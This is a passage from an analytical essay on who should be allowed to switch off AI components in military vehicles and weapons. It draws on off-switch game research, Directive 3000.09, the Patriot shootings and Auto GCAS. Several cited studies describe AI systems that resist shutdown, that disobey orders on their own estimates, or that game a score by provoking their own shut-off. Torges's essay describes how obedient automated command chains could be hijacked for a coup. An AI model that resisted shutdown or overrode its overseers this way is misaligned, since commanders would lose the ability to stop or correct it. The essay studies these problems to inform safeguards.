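Other replies question whether a machine would defer at all. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that an AI agent might not, because it may not value learning and, even if it does, may not be certain to learn what people really prefer. A driver's stop, for instance, could mean that the swerve was wrong or only that the driver felt carsick. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that when the human makes mistakes, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's preferences. It advises against machine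 learning models that ignore uncertainty.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds that an AI should never try to cause its own shut-down. If the maker scored the patrol vehicle's component only on how well it steered while in control, the component could improve its score by provoking the driver into switching it off before every difficult bend.

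These replies matter most for AI systems that can interfere with their own controls. The calculation of whose judgement improves the result applies even when the AI can't interfere, because a driver whose switch always works can make just as many mistaken stops.

### Obeying someone who makes mistakes

In the off-switch game, the human gives one answer and the game ends. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a human who gives a series of orders. The human knows what they want but sometimes gives an order that doesn't serve it. The robot uses past orders to infer what the human wants, and decides each time whether to obey.

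They define the autonomy advantage as the extra value the robot achieves by following its own estimate instead of the order. The ideal robot always obeys a human who always gives the best order. If the human makes mistakes, the ideal robot does better than an obedient one, but only by sometimes disobeying. In their simulations, the autonomy advantage was eventually larger with more erratic humans, but it took longer to build up because these humans' orders revealed less about what they wanted.

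The result from Milli and colleagues would seem to justify a component that ignores a driver's stop when it calculates that the driver is probably wrong, but only if the component has an accurate model of what people care about. They say, for example, that a self-driving car shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident. When they removed some of the human's concerns from the robot's model, the robot could do worse than if it had obeyed every order. When they added irrelevant concerns instead, the robot became more obedient and still did better than one that obeyed every order.

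In the patrol vehicle, the component might rate routes by speed, fuel and roughness, but not by the risk of ambush. When the commander hears of an ambush and orders the vehicle off a good road onto a rutted track, the order looks like a mistake on all three measures. A component that overrode such orders would keep the vehicle on the good road and drive the crew into the ambush.

Milli and colleagues tested a partial remedy. For the first ten orders, the robot simply obeys while checking how often its own method would have led to the same action. If the actions often differ, the robot is probably missing something and should go on obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the original when its model left out some of the human's concerns, and just as well when it didn't. They advise that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should err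 on the side of obedience for now.

If a commander and an AI agree on ten routine orders on a quiet road, that might show nothing about whether they would agree in an ambush. This is a good reason not to let the AI refuse a commander's order, even after months of agreement.

### Holders with aims of their own

So far the human has wanted whatever was best for the team. But someone with the power to override can judge the component perfectly and still make the wrong decision for the team, because they have something else to lose. Suppose the maker's support centre can't assess individual swerves and has to decide whether to leave on a component that is right 95% of the time. The component is worth 8.5 to the team. But the maker fears lawsuits and counts each wrong swerve as a loss of 400 instead of 20. To the maker, the component is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 400 = −10.5, so it switches the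 component off. Better data about the component's accuracy wouldn't change the maker's mind.

Economists have studied this combination of differing aims and unequal information inside companies. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior who knows little about the options will usually approve whatever a better-informed subordinate suggests, for fear of choosing something worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

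When only the commander may switch off the AI, the driver can easily end up making that decision in practice. This happens if the commander is watching the map and orders a shut-down every time the driver asks for one. Similarly, a driver who accepts every manoeuvre because there is no time to check it leaves the choice to the AI.

In their model, a superior who pays closer attention can catch more of the subordinate's self-serving suggestions. But the subordinate, expecting to be overruled, puts less effort into finding things out. Leaving out the cost of effort, the superior's average result is:

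E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

The superior is informed with probability E and then gets the full value, B. If only the subordinate is informed, the subordinate decides. This happens with probability (1 − E) × e, where e is now the subordinate's chance of being informed. The superior then gets only a fraction α of B, because the two don't want quite the same thing.

Suppose B is 10 and α is 0.7, and that the driver's chance of being informed falls by one percentage point for every percentage point the commander's rises. If the commander leaves everything to a fully informed driver, the result is 7. If the commander is informed 20% of the time, the result falls to 2 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 7 = 6.48. It exceeds 7 again only when the commander is informed more than 57% of the time. A commander who interferes occasionally, with partial knowledge, could therefore do worse than one who leaves the steering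 to the driver.

The invented figures exaggerate the danger, because a driver's own safety is a reason to watch the road. The model also assumes that an uninformed superior would rather do nothing than guess. In an office, doing nothing means a project doesn't go ahead, but in the patrol vehicle it means leaving a possibly faulty component to steer.

In the model, superiors also approve more suggestions without checking them when they are responsible for too many people or when a decision is urgent. Both conditions would apply to a support centre that monitors hundreds of vehicles. Subordinates may also withhold information when their aims differ widely from their superior's. For example, a driver who likes having the component do the tiring work might not mention small tugs on the wheel to a commander who would order the component switched off.

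Aghion and Tirole also describe a compromise they call contingent delegation. The subordinate goes ahead without approval. The superior can reverse the decision afterwards, but has to give something up to do so, and therefore steps in only when a lot is at stake. In the patrol vehicle, the driver could disable the component freely, and the commander could order it back on by radioing a reason to headquarters. The commander wouldn't bother over a few minutes of manual steering on an empty road, but probably would if the driver had switched the component off in a minefield.

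### What the contract left open

No contract or standing order can list every reason for switching off the AI. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, divide contractual rights into specific rights, which the contract spells out, and residual rights, which cover everything else. In their theory, whoever owns the asset holds the residual rights. If a publisher's contract with a printer doesn't mention a second print run, the owner of the printing press decides whether there will be one.

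Suppose the contract for the patrol vehicle lets the driver disable the component if the steering fails and lets the support centre disable it after a cyberattack. On patrol, the steering works and nobody has attacked the software, but the component keeps stopping for mines that aren't there. The contract doesn't cover this case. Under Grossman and Hart's rule, the component's owner decides whether to disable it. The owner may be the army, but if the army only leases the component, the maker decides, even though its staff are nowhere near the minefield.

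Their model assumes that once a problem arises, both sides have the same information and can renegotiate at no cost. They will then agree on the efficient solution whoever the owner is, and ownership affects only how they share the gains. These assumptions are plausible for a print run but fail in a moving vehicle, where the crew may have four seconds to act and the maker can't see the road. Without time to bargain, the owner's decision stands even if it is a bad one, so a team should write down beforehand who decides in cases the contract doesn't mention.

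Ownership also affects what people do before any dispute. In the model, both sides make investments in the relationship that a contract can't specify, and someone who expects less control invests differently. An army that knew the maker could withdraw the component at any time might spend less on training drivers to use it. A maker with no say over how the component is used might put less effort into improving it. Grossman and Hart conclude that taking control away from the people who run an activity always has potential drawbacks, which the benefits of central control have to outweigh.

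An owner can't easily avoid these drawbacks by promising to step in only when necessary. Residual rights cover situations nobody could describe in advance, so the contract can't define "necessary". Aghion and Tirole suggest that a superior who deals with many subordinates over time can build a reputation for interfering only in important matters. A maker with hundreds of vehicles in service could do the same, but the first crews to use them would have no record to judge it by.

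Grossman and Hart also assume that a change of owner doesn't by itself let anyone observe anything new. If the army bought the component, it could decide what to do about the phantom mines, but it would know no more about their cause than it did under the lease. The army would still need the maker's data, and someone able to interpret them, to judge whether the component was at fault.

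## Control by the commander alone

An army that owns the patrol vehicle's AI still has to decide which of its people may switch the AI off. The simplest answer is to give that right only to the commander.

### How the order travels

In the patrol vehicle, the driver feels the wheel pull left and reports it over the intercom. The commander decides and says "steering off". The driver repeats the order, takes a firm grip on the wheel and presses the switch. If the commander has a switch too, the driver still needs a warning, because someone has to be steering when the component stops.

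Until the order comes, the driver may report the fault, brake and, unless the unit's rules forbid it, hold the wheel straight against a swerve. Holding the wheel overrides one of the AI's outputs, while commander-only control reserves only the right to disable the AI. The two can be hard to separate in practice, because a driver who resists every swerve for ten minutes has more or less switched off the AI's steering without an order. A strict unit could forbid overrides as well, but few drivers would ask permission before keeping the vehicle out of a ditch.

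In a larger unit, "the commander" could mean several people. If the company commander keeps the right to disable the AI, the driver's report goes up through the crew commander and the platoon leader, and the order comes back the same way. If the company commander delegates that right to each crew commander, the driver gets the order directly from someone in the same cabin.

The unit also has to decide who may switch off the AI when the commander can't. The crew commander may be wounded, or may have climbed out to talk to a farmer when the driver suddenly has to move the vehicle. Armies already name a succession of command for such cases, but the equipment has to let the successor use the switch. If the switch needs a key and the key is in the commander's pocket, the driver can't switch off the AI even after taking over the right to do so.

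### Directive 3000.09

The main US military policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). No clause in it reserves deactivation to commanders. It requires designs that let "commanders and operators" exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system. The controls must give trained operators clear procedures for activating and deactivating system functions. The previous version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), had the same requirement.

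However, this requirement means only that the person at the console must be able to deactivate the weapon. It doesn't settle whether that person needs an order first, so a unit's standing orders could still reserve the decision for the commander. The department's ethical principles, which the directive repeats, call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior", but they don't specify who should do it either.

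Under the directive, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Some of these weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning a person can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The directive doesn't require this of every autonomous weapon, but every weapon it covers must keep its engagements within a time, an area and other limits that match what commanders and operators intend. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing.

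The directive also requires commanders to use a weapon in line with its design, testing and approval. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Supervised weapons are exempt if they defend a base or a crewed vehicle against sudden attacks by missiles or other equipment, but a commander needs the same approval to use or modify an exempt weapon for another purpose.

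The directive doesn't cover unarmed platforms, so if the patrol vehicle carries no weapon, the army has to look elsewhere for a rule about its steering.

The 2023 version was still current in June 2026, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). That month, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews afterwards. The update is supposed to ensure that the military adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The update might bring the policy closer to commander-only control or change very little. News searches up to 4 December 2026 found no updated directive, though the department may have issued one without publishing it.

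### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

International law doesn't settle who may deactivate an autonomous weapon either. Countries have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's latest review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. The delegates gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

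Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, but the United States, Israel and Russia objected, and the convention works by consensus, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

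News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that the experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the conference. But countries had not adopted a protocol on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026, so no treaty rule written for these weapons gave commanders, operators or anyone else the power to deactivate them.

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military one, and it doesn't reserve that duty to any rank. A state that lets only commanders stop a weapon must therefore make sure that what the operator sees reaches the commander in time.

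### Why give the right to one person

If only the commander may disable the component, an investigator knows whom to ask why it was on. This fits how armies already assign responsibility. The White House memorandum, for example, holds commanders and heads of agencies accountable for keeping the use of AI within the law on civil liberties. But a commander can be responsible for a decision without being the only person allowed to make it. Commanders are already responsible for how their drivers brake, even though drivers don't need an order to brake.

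A better reason for giving the commander sole control is that the commander knows more about the mission. The driver may want to switch off the automatic steering because it keeps swerving at shadows, but the commander may know that the next two kilometres are mined and that it detects disturbed soil better than a tired driver does. Ten false swerves could then be worth tolerating.

Letting only the commander switch off the AI prevents people from undoing each other's decisions. Suppose the driver and the commander each have a single button that switches the AI component on and off. If both notice the same fault and press within a second of each other, the component goes off and comes straight back on, but each of them believes it is off. Sole control also lets the commander coordinate a shutdown across several vehicles. In a convoy that relies on AI to keep the vehicles apart in thick dust,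 a driver who switches it off alone may brake too late for the truck in front. A convoy commander could slow all the vehicles down before ordering anyone to switch off.

### Delay, lost links and divided attention

These advantages depend on the commander hearing about the fault in time. A commander sitting beside the driver might need only a few seconds. If only the company commander may switch off the AI, and the request and order take three ten-second radio exchanges, a vehicle moving at 15 metres a second covers 450 metres before anyone presses the switch.

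The radio may also fail. The directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of weapon failure, and militaries want autonomous systems partly because they keep working when the link to headquarters is down. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by ARI, a US advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, points out that no human can step in at such times. Under commander-only control, a unit therefore needs a rule for when the commander can't be reached. The rule could tell subordinates to leave the component on, or let the most senior person present decide. The second option seems better for a vehicle with people in it, but it lets an enemy with a jammer change who may switch the component off.

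A commander may also have too many systems to look after. Suppose each vehicle in a company has a doubtful event about every 20 minutes, and the company commander needs a minute on average to deal with one. With ten vehicles, the commander is busy half the time. If the events come at random and some take much longer than others, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time from a driver's report to the commander's decision:

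average time = handling time ÷ (1 − share of time busy)

| Vehicles | Share of time busy | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1.3 minutes |
| 10 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 10 minutes |

With 20 vehicles, the queue would keep growing. The numbers are invented, but real waiting times also rise slowly at first and then very steeply, so a commander who copes well with ten vehicles may be overwhelmed by eighteen. Events in a real battle also tend to come all at once, which makes the wait even longer.

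Someone who had to approve a thousand targets a day, working around the clock, would have about 86 seconds for each. A commander under this kind of pressure can save time by trusting the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy organisation, argues that a person who does not understand why an AI system recommended a strike "cannot meaningfully authorize it".

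US doctrine may be moving towards humans making decisions less often. In April 2026, the Pentagon approved an unpublished revision of its targeting doctrine, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revision's chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

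A commander can't order a shut-off in response to a fault that nobody is looking for. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, since there were more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

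### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Two incidents in the Iraq war show several of these problems together. The Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, its crew must order each launch. In automatic mode, the computer launches unless the crew stops it.

On the night of 22 to 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence published its inquiry's findings in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). As the Tornado descended, its flight path matched the battery's computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The aircraft's identification equipment was not working, so it didn't reply to the battery's query. The Patriot crew believed a missile was coming for them and fired.

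A person made the final decision and had about a minute to make it. The inquiry found that the system would probably have stopped classifying the aircraft as a missile if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. But the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had focused on recognising threats in general, not on identifying false alarms.

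Battalion headquarters was badly placed to help because the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach the battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. Headquarters had more of that picture than the crew did, which supports part of the case for control by commanders. But a commander's knowledge is of little use when it can't reach the people at the console.

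On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the unit had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). An officer at battalion level ordered the crew to bring the launchers to readiness, but did not mean to order a launch. The system was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready. The commander was in contact with the battery and had time to give an order, but did not expect the effect it had.

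In *Patriot System Performance* (2005), the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, described the Patriot system's operation as largely automatic, which suits a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, the Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles in about 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If a computer mistook just one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would report about four false missiles in that time. For a crew that trusted it every time, about four of 13 targets would be friendly aircraft.

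The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, along with changes to the software, displays and training. This is sensible, but control alone would not have saved the Tornado, because the operators who shot it down already had control and needed a better reason to doubt the computer.

### Limits set in advance

If commanders are too slow or too busy to intervene, they can decide beforehand what the component may do. *Meaningful Human Command* takes roughly this view, and Directive 3000.09's limits on time and area are consistent with it.

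Before the patrol leaves, the commander could tell the component to stay on the paved road, keep below 40 kilometres an hour and hand the steering back whenever the sun is low. The component would check each planned movement against these limits and refuse the movement, slow down or alert the driver. This requires no radio link or last-second decision. The same limits can cover eighteen vehicles as easily as one, and engineers can test whether the component obeys them.

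The commander has to foresee what will matter. A rule to stay on the paved road protects the crew from mines on the verge, but it also stops the component from leaving the road to avoid a child. If the commander adds an exception for people on the road, a false detection of a person can send the vehicle into the mines. More exceptions also make the component's behavior harder to predict.

The component also has to detect when it has reached a limit. If its position reading is wrong by five metres, the vehicle may leave the road while the component's records still show it on the tarmac. A separate, simpler device could enforce the most important limits where a basic sensor is enough, as with a speed limit. But enforcing a rule against steering towards people requires the same kind of detection that may be at fault.

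The Tornado case shows that experts can set poor limits even without time pressure. The Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were a kind of preset rule. Experts based them on the many such missiles available worldwide instead of the threat Iraq posed, so the crew applied a rule that was too broad for the war they were in. A commander who sets limits therefore needs to know what the factory settings assume and review the limits whenever the mission changes.

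### Whether preset rules should bind the commander too

Some of the same considerations support a stricter arrangement, in which the commander sets the AI's limits before the mission and can't override it until the mission is over. People make better decisions when they have time, advice and sleep. If they are more likely to be wrong in an emergency, an emergency override lets them replace their earlier decision with a worse one.

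In the earlier swerve example, overriding a component that is correct 95% of the time helps only if the person misjudges fewer than about 9.5% of swerves. Suppose a commander misjudges 8% of swerves in calm conditions and 25% under fire. The commander's overrides raise the average result from 8.5 to about 8.7 in calm conditions but lower it to about 6.9 under fire, so a rule that forbade overrides under fire would do better.

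This assumes that the component works as well in an emergency as on a quiet road. If smoke and debris confuse its sensors under fire and it falls to 70% correct, the component alone yields 1, while the commander who is wrong a quarter of the time raises the result to 3.75. The argument for binding the commander therefore depends on whether the component or the person gets worse faster. ARI argues that both get worse together, since the conditions that make autonomy most useful are also those in which current AI models are most fragile and automation bias is at its worst.

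A team can measure some of this before a mission by testing the component in smoke and the commander in a noisy simulator after a night without sleep. A preset rule suits the automatic system that pulls fighter aircraft away from the ground, because the danger is well defined and the pilot may have no time to react. Preset rules work less well for a vehicle in an ambush, since the enemy will look for situations they don't cover.

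The Ethiopian Airlines crew went against the FAA's instruction to leave the trim switches in cutout, but only after finding that they couldn't trim by hand. A rule that removes the override has to provide a working fallback, or people will have good reason to break it.

A less drastic rule would let the commander tighten the limits at any time but require a short delay or a second person's agreement to loosen them. The commander could then halt the vehicle at once but couldn't switch off its protection against driving into a minefield in a moment of panic. This works only if stopping is the safer choice. In an ambush it may not be, and the delay would then keep the crew under attack for longer.

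### A single point of failure

Besides being too slow, too busy or mistaken, a commander might be malicious, or someone else might be giving orders in the commander's name. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, Torges (2026) argues that AI could make this much more dangerous.

Armies break large orders into smaller ones. "Take and hold this island" becomes thousands of orders to steer ships, prepare landing craft and fire at particular targets. The commander at the top controls the force only because the people below carry out these orders. They usually do, but they can also question an order that doesn't fit what they see, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is plainly illegal. A bad order therefore doesn't automatically spread through the whole force.

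Torges asks what happens when perfectly obedient machines replace human subordinates. Air forces are already developing drones that fly under the direction of a single crewed aircraft, replacing human wingmen who might have hesitated. The next step is a lead drone that receives a general task, such as suppressing the air defences in a sector, and directs the others by itself. A military could in principle go on to automate each higher level of command until a single human commands a fully automated force. Whoever controlled that person's post would control the whole force.

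Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of five officers, and each has a 30% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the order goes through only 17% of the time (0.7⁵). If obedient machines replace four of them, it goes through 70% of the time. Real officers influence each other, so the true difference may be smaller, but the risk still grows as fewer people control a decisive part of the force, even while some humans remain.

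According to Torges, a foreign enemy could exploit this by hacking the systems near the top, an insider could use the force to stage a coup, or the AI systems could make catastrophic mistakes or pursue aims of their own. He expects militaries to drift into this position even if nobody wants it, because automated forces are faster and don't get tired, and a country whose rival has them will be under pressure to adopt them too. He looks to nuclear command for safeguards, and notes that commanders tend to resist the ones that would constrain them.

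One objection is that human refusal is a weak safeguard. Soldiers have carried out many plainly illegal orders, and they sometimes refuse good ones. A machine might leave a complete record of who ordered what. The objection is fair, but a record helps mainly after the event, and a successful coup could put the plotters in charge of the investigation.

Another objection is that the extreme case is far off. Militaries still employ large numbers of people, and different services buy different systems, so one break-in may not reach all of them. Torges's argument is about the direction of change and doesn't claim that such a force exists. It is strongest where many units share the same software and take orders from the same few posts.

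Besides obeying or refusing orders, subordinates also judge the information they pass to their superiors. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a satellite warning of American missiles, judged it false and reported a malfunction. Nobody had given him an order to attack that he could disobey, but he kept bad information from reaching the people who might have given one. A machine that passed every warning up the chain of command without checking it would remove this protection as well.

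Commander-only control makes the problem worse because it takes away the remaining people's right to switch off a machine that is carrying out a bad order. If the driver could disable the patrol vehicle's steering without permission, the driver could stop it from following a false route sent by an intruder. A swarm of drones under a lead drone has no driver, so giving subordinates the right to disable the drones would protect nobody unless the military also kept some people in subordinate roles.

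## Control by the person who works with the component

If the driver may switch off the AI without asking, the driver doesn't have to wait for an order. For example, when the driver of a patrol vehicle feels the wheel pull left toward a ditch, the driver can press the switch, steer by hand and say "steering manual" over the intercom. The commander may disagree, but only after the driver has steered away from the ditch.

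A driver who switches off the AI still has to tell the commander. A commander who thinks the AI is steering might order a speed that a tired driver can't manage by hand. If the same switch turns off the hazard warnings, the commander may also want to assign someone to watch for hazards.

When the person who works with the AI controls its switch, the team relies on that person to use it at the right moments. Fighter pilots, car drivers and factory workers have had similar rights for years, and researchers have measured how well judges, managers and doctors overrule a computer.

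### The ground-collision system on fighter aircraft

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, pulls fighters away from the ground. A member of its development team told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the F-16 had six different warning systems before Auto GCAS, and that the accident rate per flight hour hadn't changed. A warning can't help a pilot who has passed out. Pilots also found that many warnings came too early, and ignored them or switched the systems off.

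The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a stored map of the terrain, and takes the controls from the pilot if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. According to Koltai, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, it acts when the time available to avoid hitting the ground is down to 1.5 seconds. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second covers 375 metres in that time. The system rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot.

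*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how test pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached their own comfort limit and rated their anxiety. These flights showed the developers how late the system had to act for pilots not to consider it a nuisance. It also had to act early enough for the pull-up to clear the ground. The system's three design priorities were, in order, to do no harm, not to get in the pilot's way, and to avoid the collision. Avoiding the collision came last because pilots are allowed to turn the system off, and it can't protect them once they do.

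The pilot can also see when the system is about to act, because two arrows on the head-up display move towards each other as the aircraft nears that point. A pilot who is awake can then pull up first. According to Host, in *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*, the system on the F-35A prompts the pilot to act and takes over only if the pilot doesn't respond.

Pilots can cancel a recovery, but the testers learned to limit how pilots could intervene. An article on the website of NLR, the Dutch aerospace laboratory, describes an early test version that let pilots override the autopilot at any time, because they insisted on final authority over their aircraft. In steep terrain, even a slight push in the wrong direction took the aircraft below its minimum height, and an override of 0.3 seconds could mean losing hundreds of feet of altitude. The team then blocked the pilot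 from controlling roll and yaw during a recovery. The pilot could still pull up harder, within limits, and could always disable the whole system with a paddle switch on the control stick.

In that version, the pilot had an unlimited right to disable the system but only a limited right to override it. This makes sense when combining human and machine steering is worse than using either alone. A patrol vehicle has the same problem if the driver and the AI try to dodge a rock on opposite sides.

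Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. One of the pilots, a trainee with the call sign Ocho, had lost consciousness in the air, so a switch would not have helped him. He later visited the test team at Edwards Air Force Base, according to Air Force Reserve Command. Many pilots resisted the system at first, but Mark Skoog, a NASA engineer who worked on it, said in AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* that they changed their minds within weeks of its introduction.

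Figures on unwanted activations are much harder to find. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups in 103 test flights without a failure, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1 in 560. The tests are also little guide to how often the system would interrupt a normal mission, because the test pilots were flying at the ground on purpose. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* mentions changes since 2010 to make nuisance activations less likely, but gives no count of them. Without that count, nobody outside the programme can compare the number of lives saved with the number of missions disturbed.

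The evidence on pilots' trust comes from interviews with 15 test pilots. False alarms mattered most to them. These pilots had worked with the system for a median of two and a half years and mostly thought highly of its engineers, so squadron pilots might have been less patient. Lyons and colleagues also worry that pilots may trust the system too much, since a pilot who expects a rescue may fly more aggressively.

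Auto GCAS shows that a person can keep the right to disable a machine that acts faster than they do, provided they rarely have a reason to use that right. Because the pilot of a single-seat fighter is both commander and operator, the example can't show which of the two should hold the switch.

### Why drivers turn off driver assistance

Car drivers have less training and more freedom. *Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies* describes a study of 983 vehicles from nine manufacturers that were in for service during 2016. All had a system that warns, brakes or steers to keep the car in its lane. Researchers checked which functions were on:

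| Function | Switched on |
|---|---|
| Blind spot monitoring | 99% |
| Rear cross-traffic alert | 97% |
| Front crash prevention | 93% |
| Driver monitoring alert | 90% |
| Lane maintenance | 51% |

Drivers left almost everything else on but had turned off lane maintenance in about half the cars. Owners who had turned it off were more likely to call the warnings distracting and unnecessary. *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, explains that these alerts can go off often in normal driving when there is no danger nearby. Beeps seemed to annoy people more than a vibrating seat or steering wheel.

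How easily drivers could switch a system off also mattered. They could turn off most of the lane systems with one button, but in the Volvo XC90 they had to go through several steps in a menu, and its active lane-keeping was on in 86% of cases.

IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* reports that, in a later study, the systems were active in 87% of nearly 2,400 vehicles brought to dealerships around Washington, D.C. An official quoted in AASHTO Journal's *IIHS Study* called the new designs "a little harder to turn off and a lot less annoying". Either change could explain why drivers leave the systems on, and the 87% doesn't show how much each contributed. Drivers who leave a system on because it has stopped bothering them have probably judged it better, but if they leave it on because they can't find the menu, the maker has only made it harder for them to act on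 their objections.

The same researchers found visual speed warnings turned on in 70% of vehicles and audible ones in only 14%. A driver who turns off the sound may be trying to concentrate or may just like to speed.

All these figures come from cars parked in a workshop. Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2025), in *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, counted only systems that keep their last setting when the engine restarts, so if a function was off, someone had left it off. The settings don't show whether the driver turned the function off at a good moment, or would have turned it off during a dangerous swerve. They do show that when a component is often wrong in small ways, people disable it permanently instead of overriding it case by case, and so lose its help when it would have been right.

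A patrol vehicle's driver could easily switch off the automated steering after a week of swerves at shadows. Letting the driver correct the steering without switching it off could help. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, owners of cars that allow this were 40% to 48% less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. Owners of the other cars may be reluctant to step in because turning the system back on is a nuisance. This was a survey, however, so the owners may not act as they said they would.

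### Stop-work authority and the line cord

Stop-work authority is a much older form of self-service control, used in industry. It lets anyone on a site halt a job they believe is dangerous, whatever their rank. A 2013 US rule requires it on offshore oil and gas facilities. Anyone who sees an imminent risk of death, serious injury or major environmental harm may stop the work without fear of reprisal, and those told to stop must do so at once. The person in charge of the activity must make sure it stops safely. Work resumes only when the person with ultimate authority on the facility decides the danger is over, and someone must record that decision in writing.

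Everyone may stop the work, but only one person may restart it. Under the same rule, the driver of the patrol vehicle could disable the steering, but only the commander could restart it. This would also keep the two from accidentally undoing each other's stop.

In Toyota's factories, a worker who spots a defect pulls a cord along the assembly line, and a team leader comes to help. The line keeps moving until the end of that work station and stops only if the two can't solve the problem by then. The worker can call for a stop without asking anyone, but a more experienced person has up to a minute or so to cancel it. That delay is too long for a swerve, but the method would suit a slower fault, such as a hazard display that keeps showing phantom obstacles while the driver can still steer.

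When Toyota and General Motors reopened a troubled GM factory in California in 1984, GM managers were uneasy about giving its workers the power to stop the line. John Shook, who worked for Toyota at the time, recalls in *How to Change a Culture* (2010) that Toyota told the managers it meant to give workers an obligation to stop it. The factory's quality soon improved dramatically with mostly the same workers. This policy can't explain all of the improvement, because Toyota also changed the training, management and job security.

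People often don't use such rights. The consultancy RAD Group surveyed more than 2,600 employees and reported in the magazine Drilling Contractor in 2011 that they stepped in on only about two in five of the unsafe acts they saw. Many said they expected the other person to become defensive or angry, which is a plausible reason for not stepping in. The exact share is less reliable, because the figures are self-reported and the company sells training on the subject.

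A driver can turn off a machine without offending a colleague, but doing so can feel like contradicting the commander if the commander has just praised the new steering or chose the route assuming it would work. A rule that stopping is a duty, like Toyota's, makes this easier because the driver can point to it.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

A person may be willing to stop a machine and still be wrong to do so. As the earlier swerve example showed, a person who overrides a good component has to be quite accurate to improve the result. The most careful measurement of such overrides comes from a courtroom.

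*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail decisions in a large city in the eastern United States from October 2016 to March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judge could follow or override the recommendation. The data cover 62 judges and 37,855 cases.

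Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall. To find out whether the overrides helped, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a judge who detains nearly everyone will see little misconduct even without predicting it well. If a judge released 83% of defendants, they compared those defendants with the 83% whom the algorithm rated least risky.

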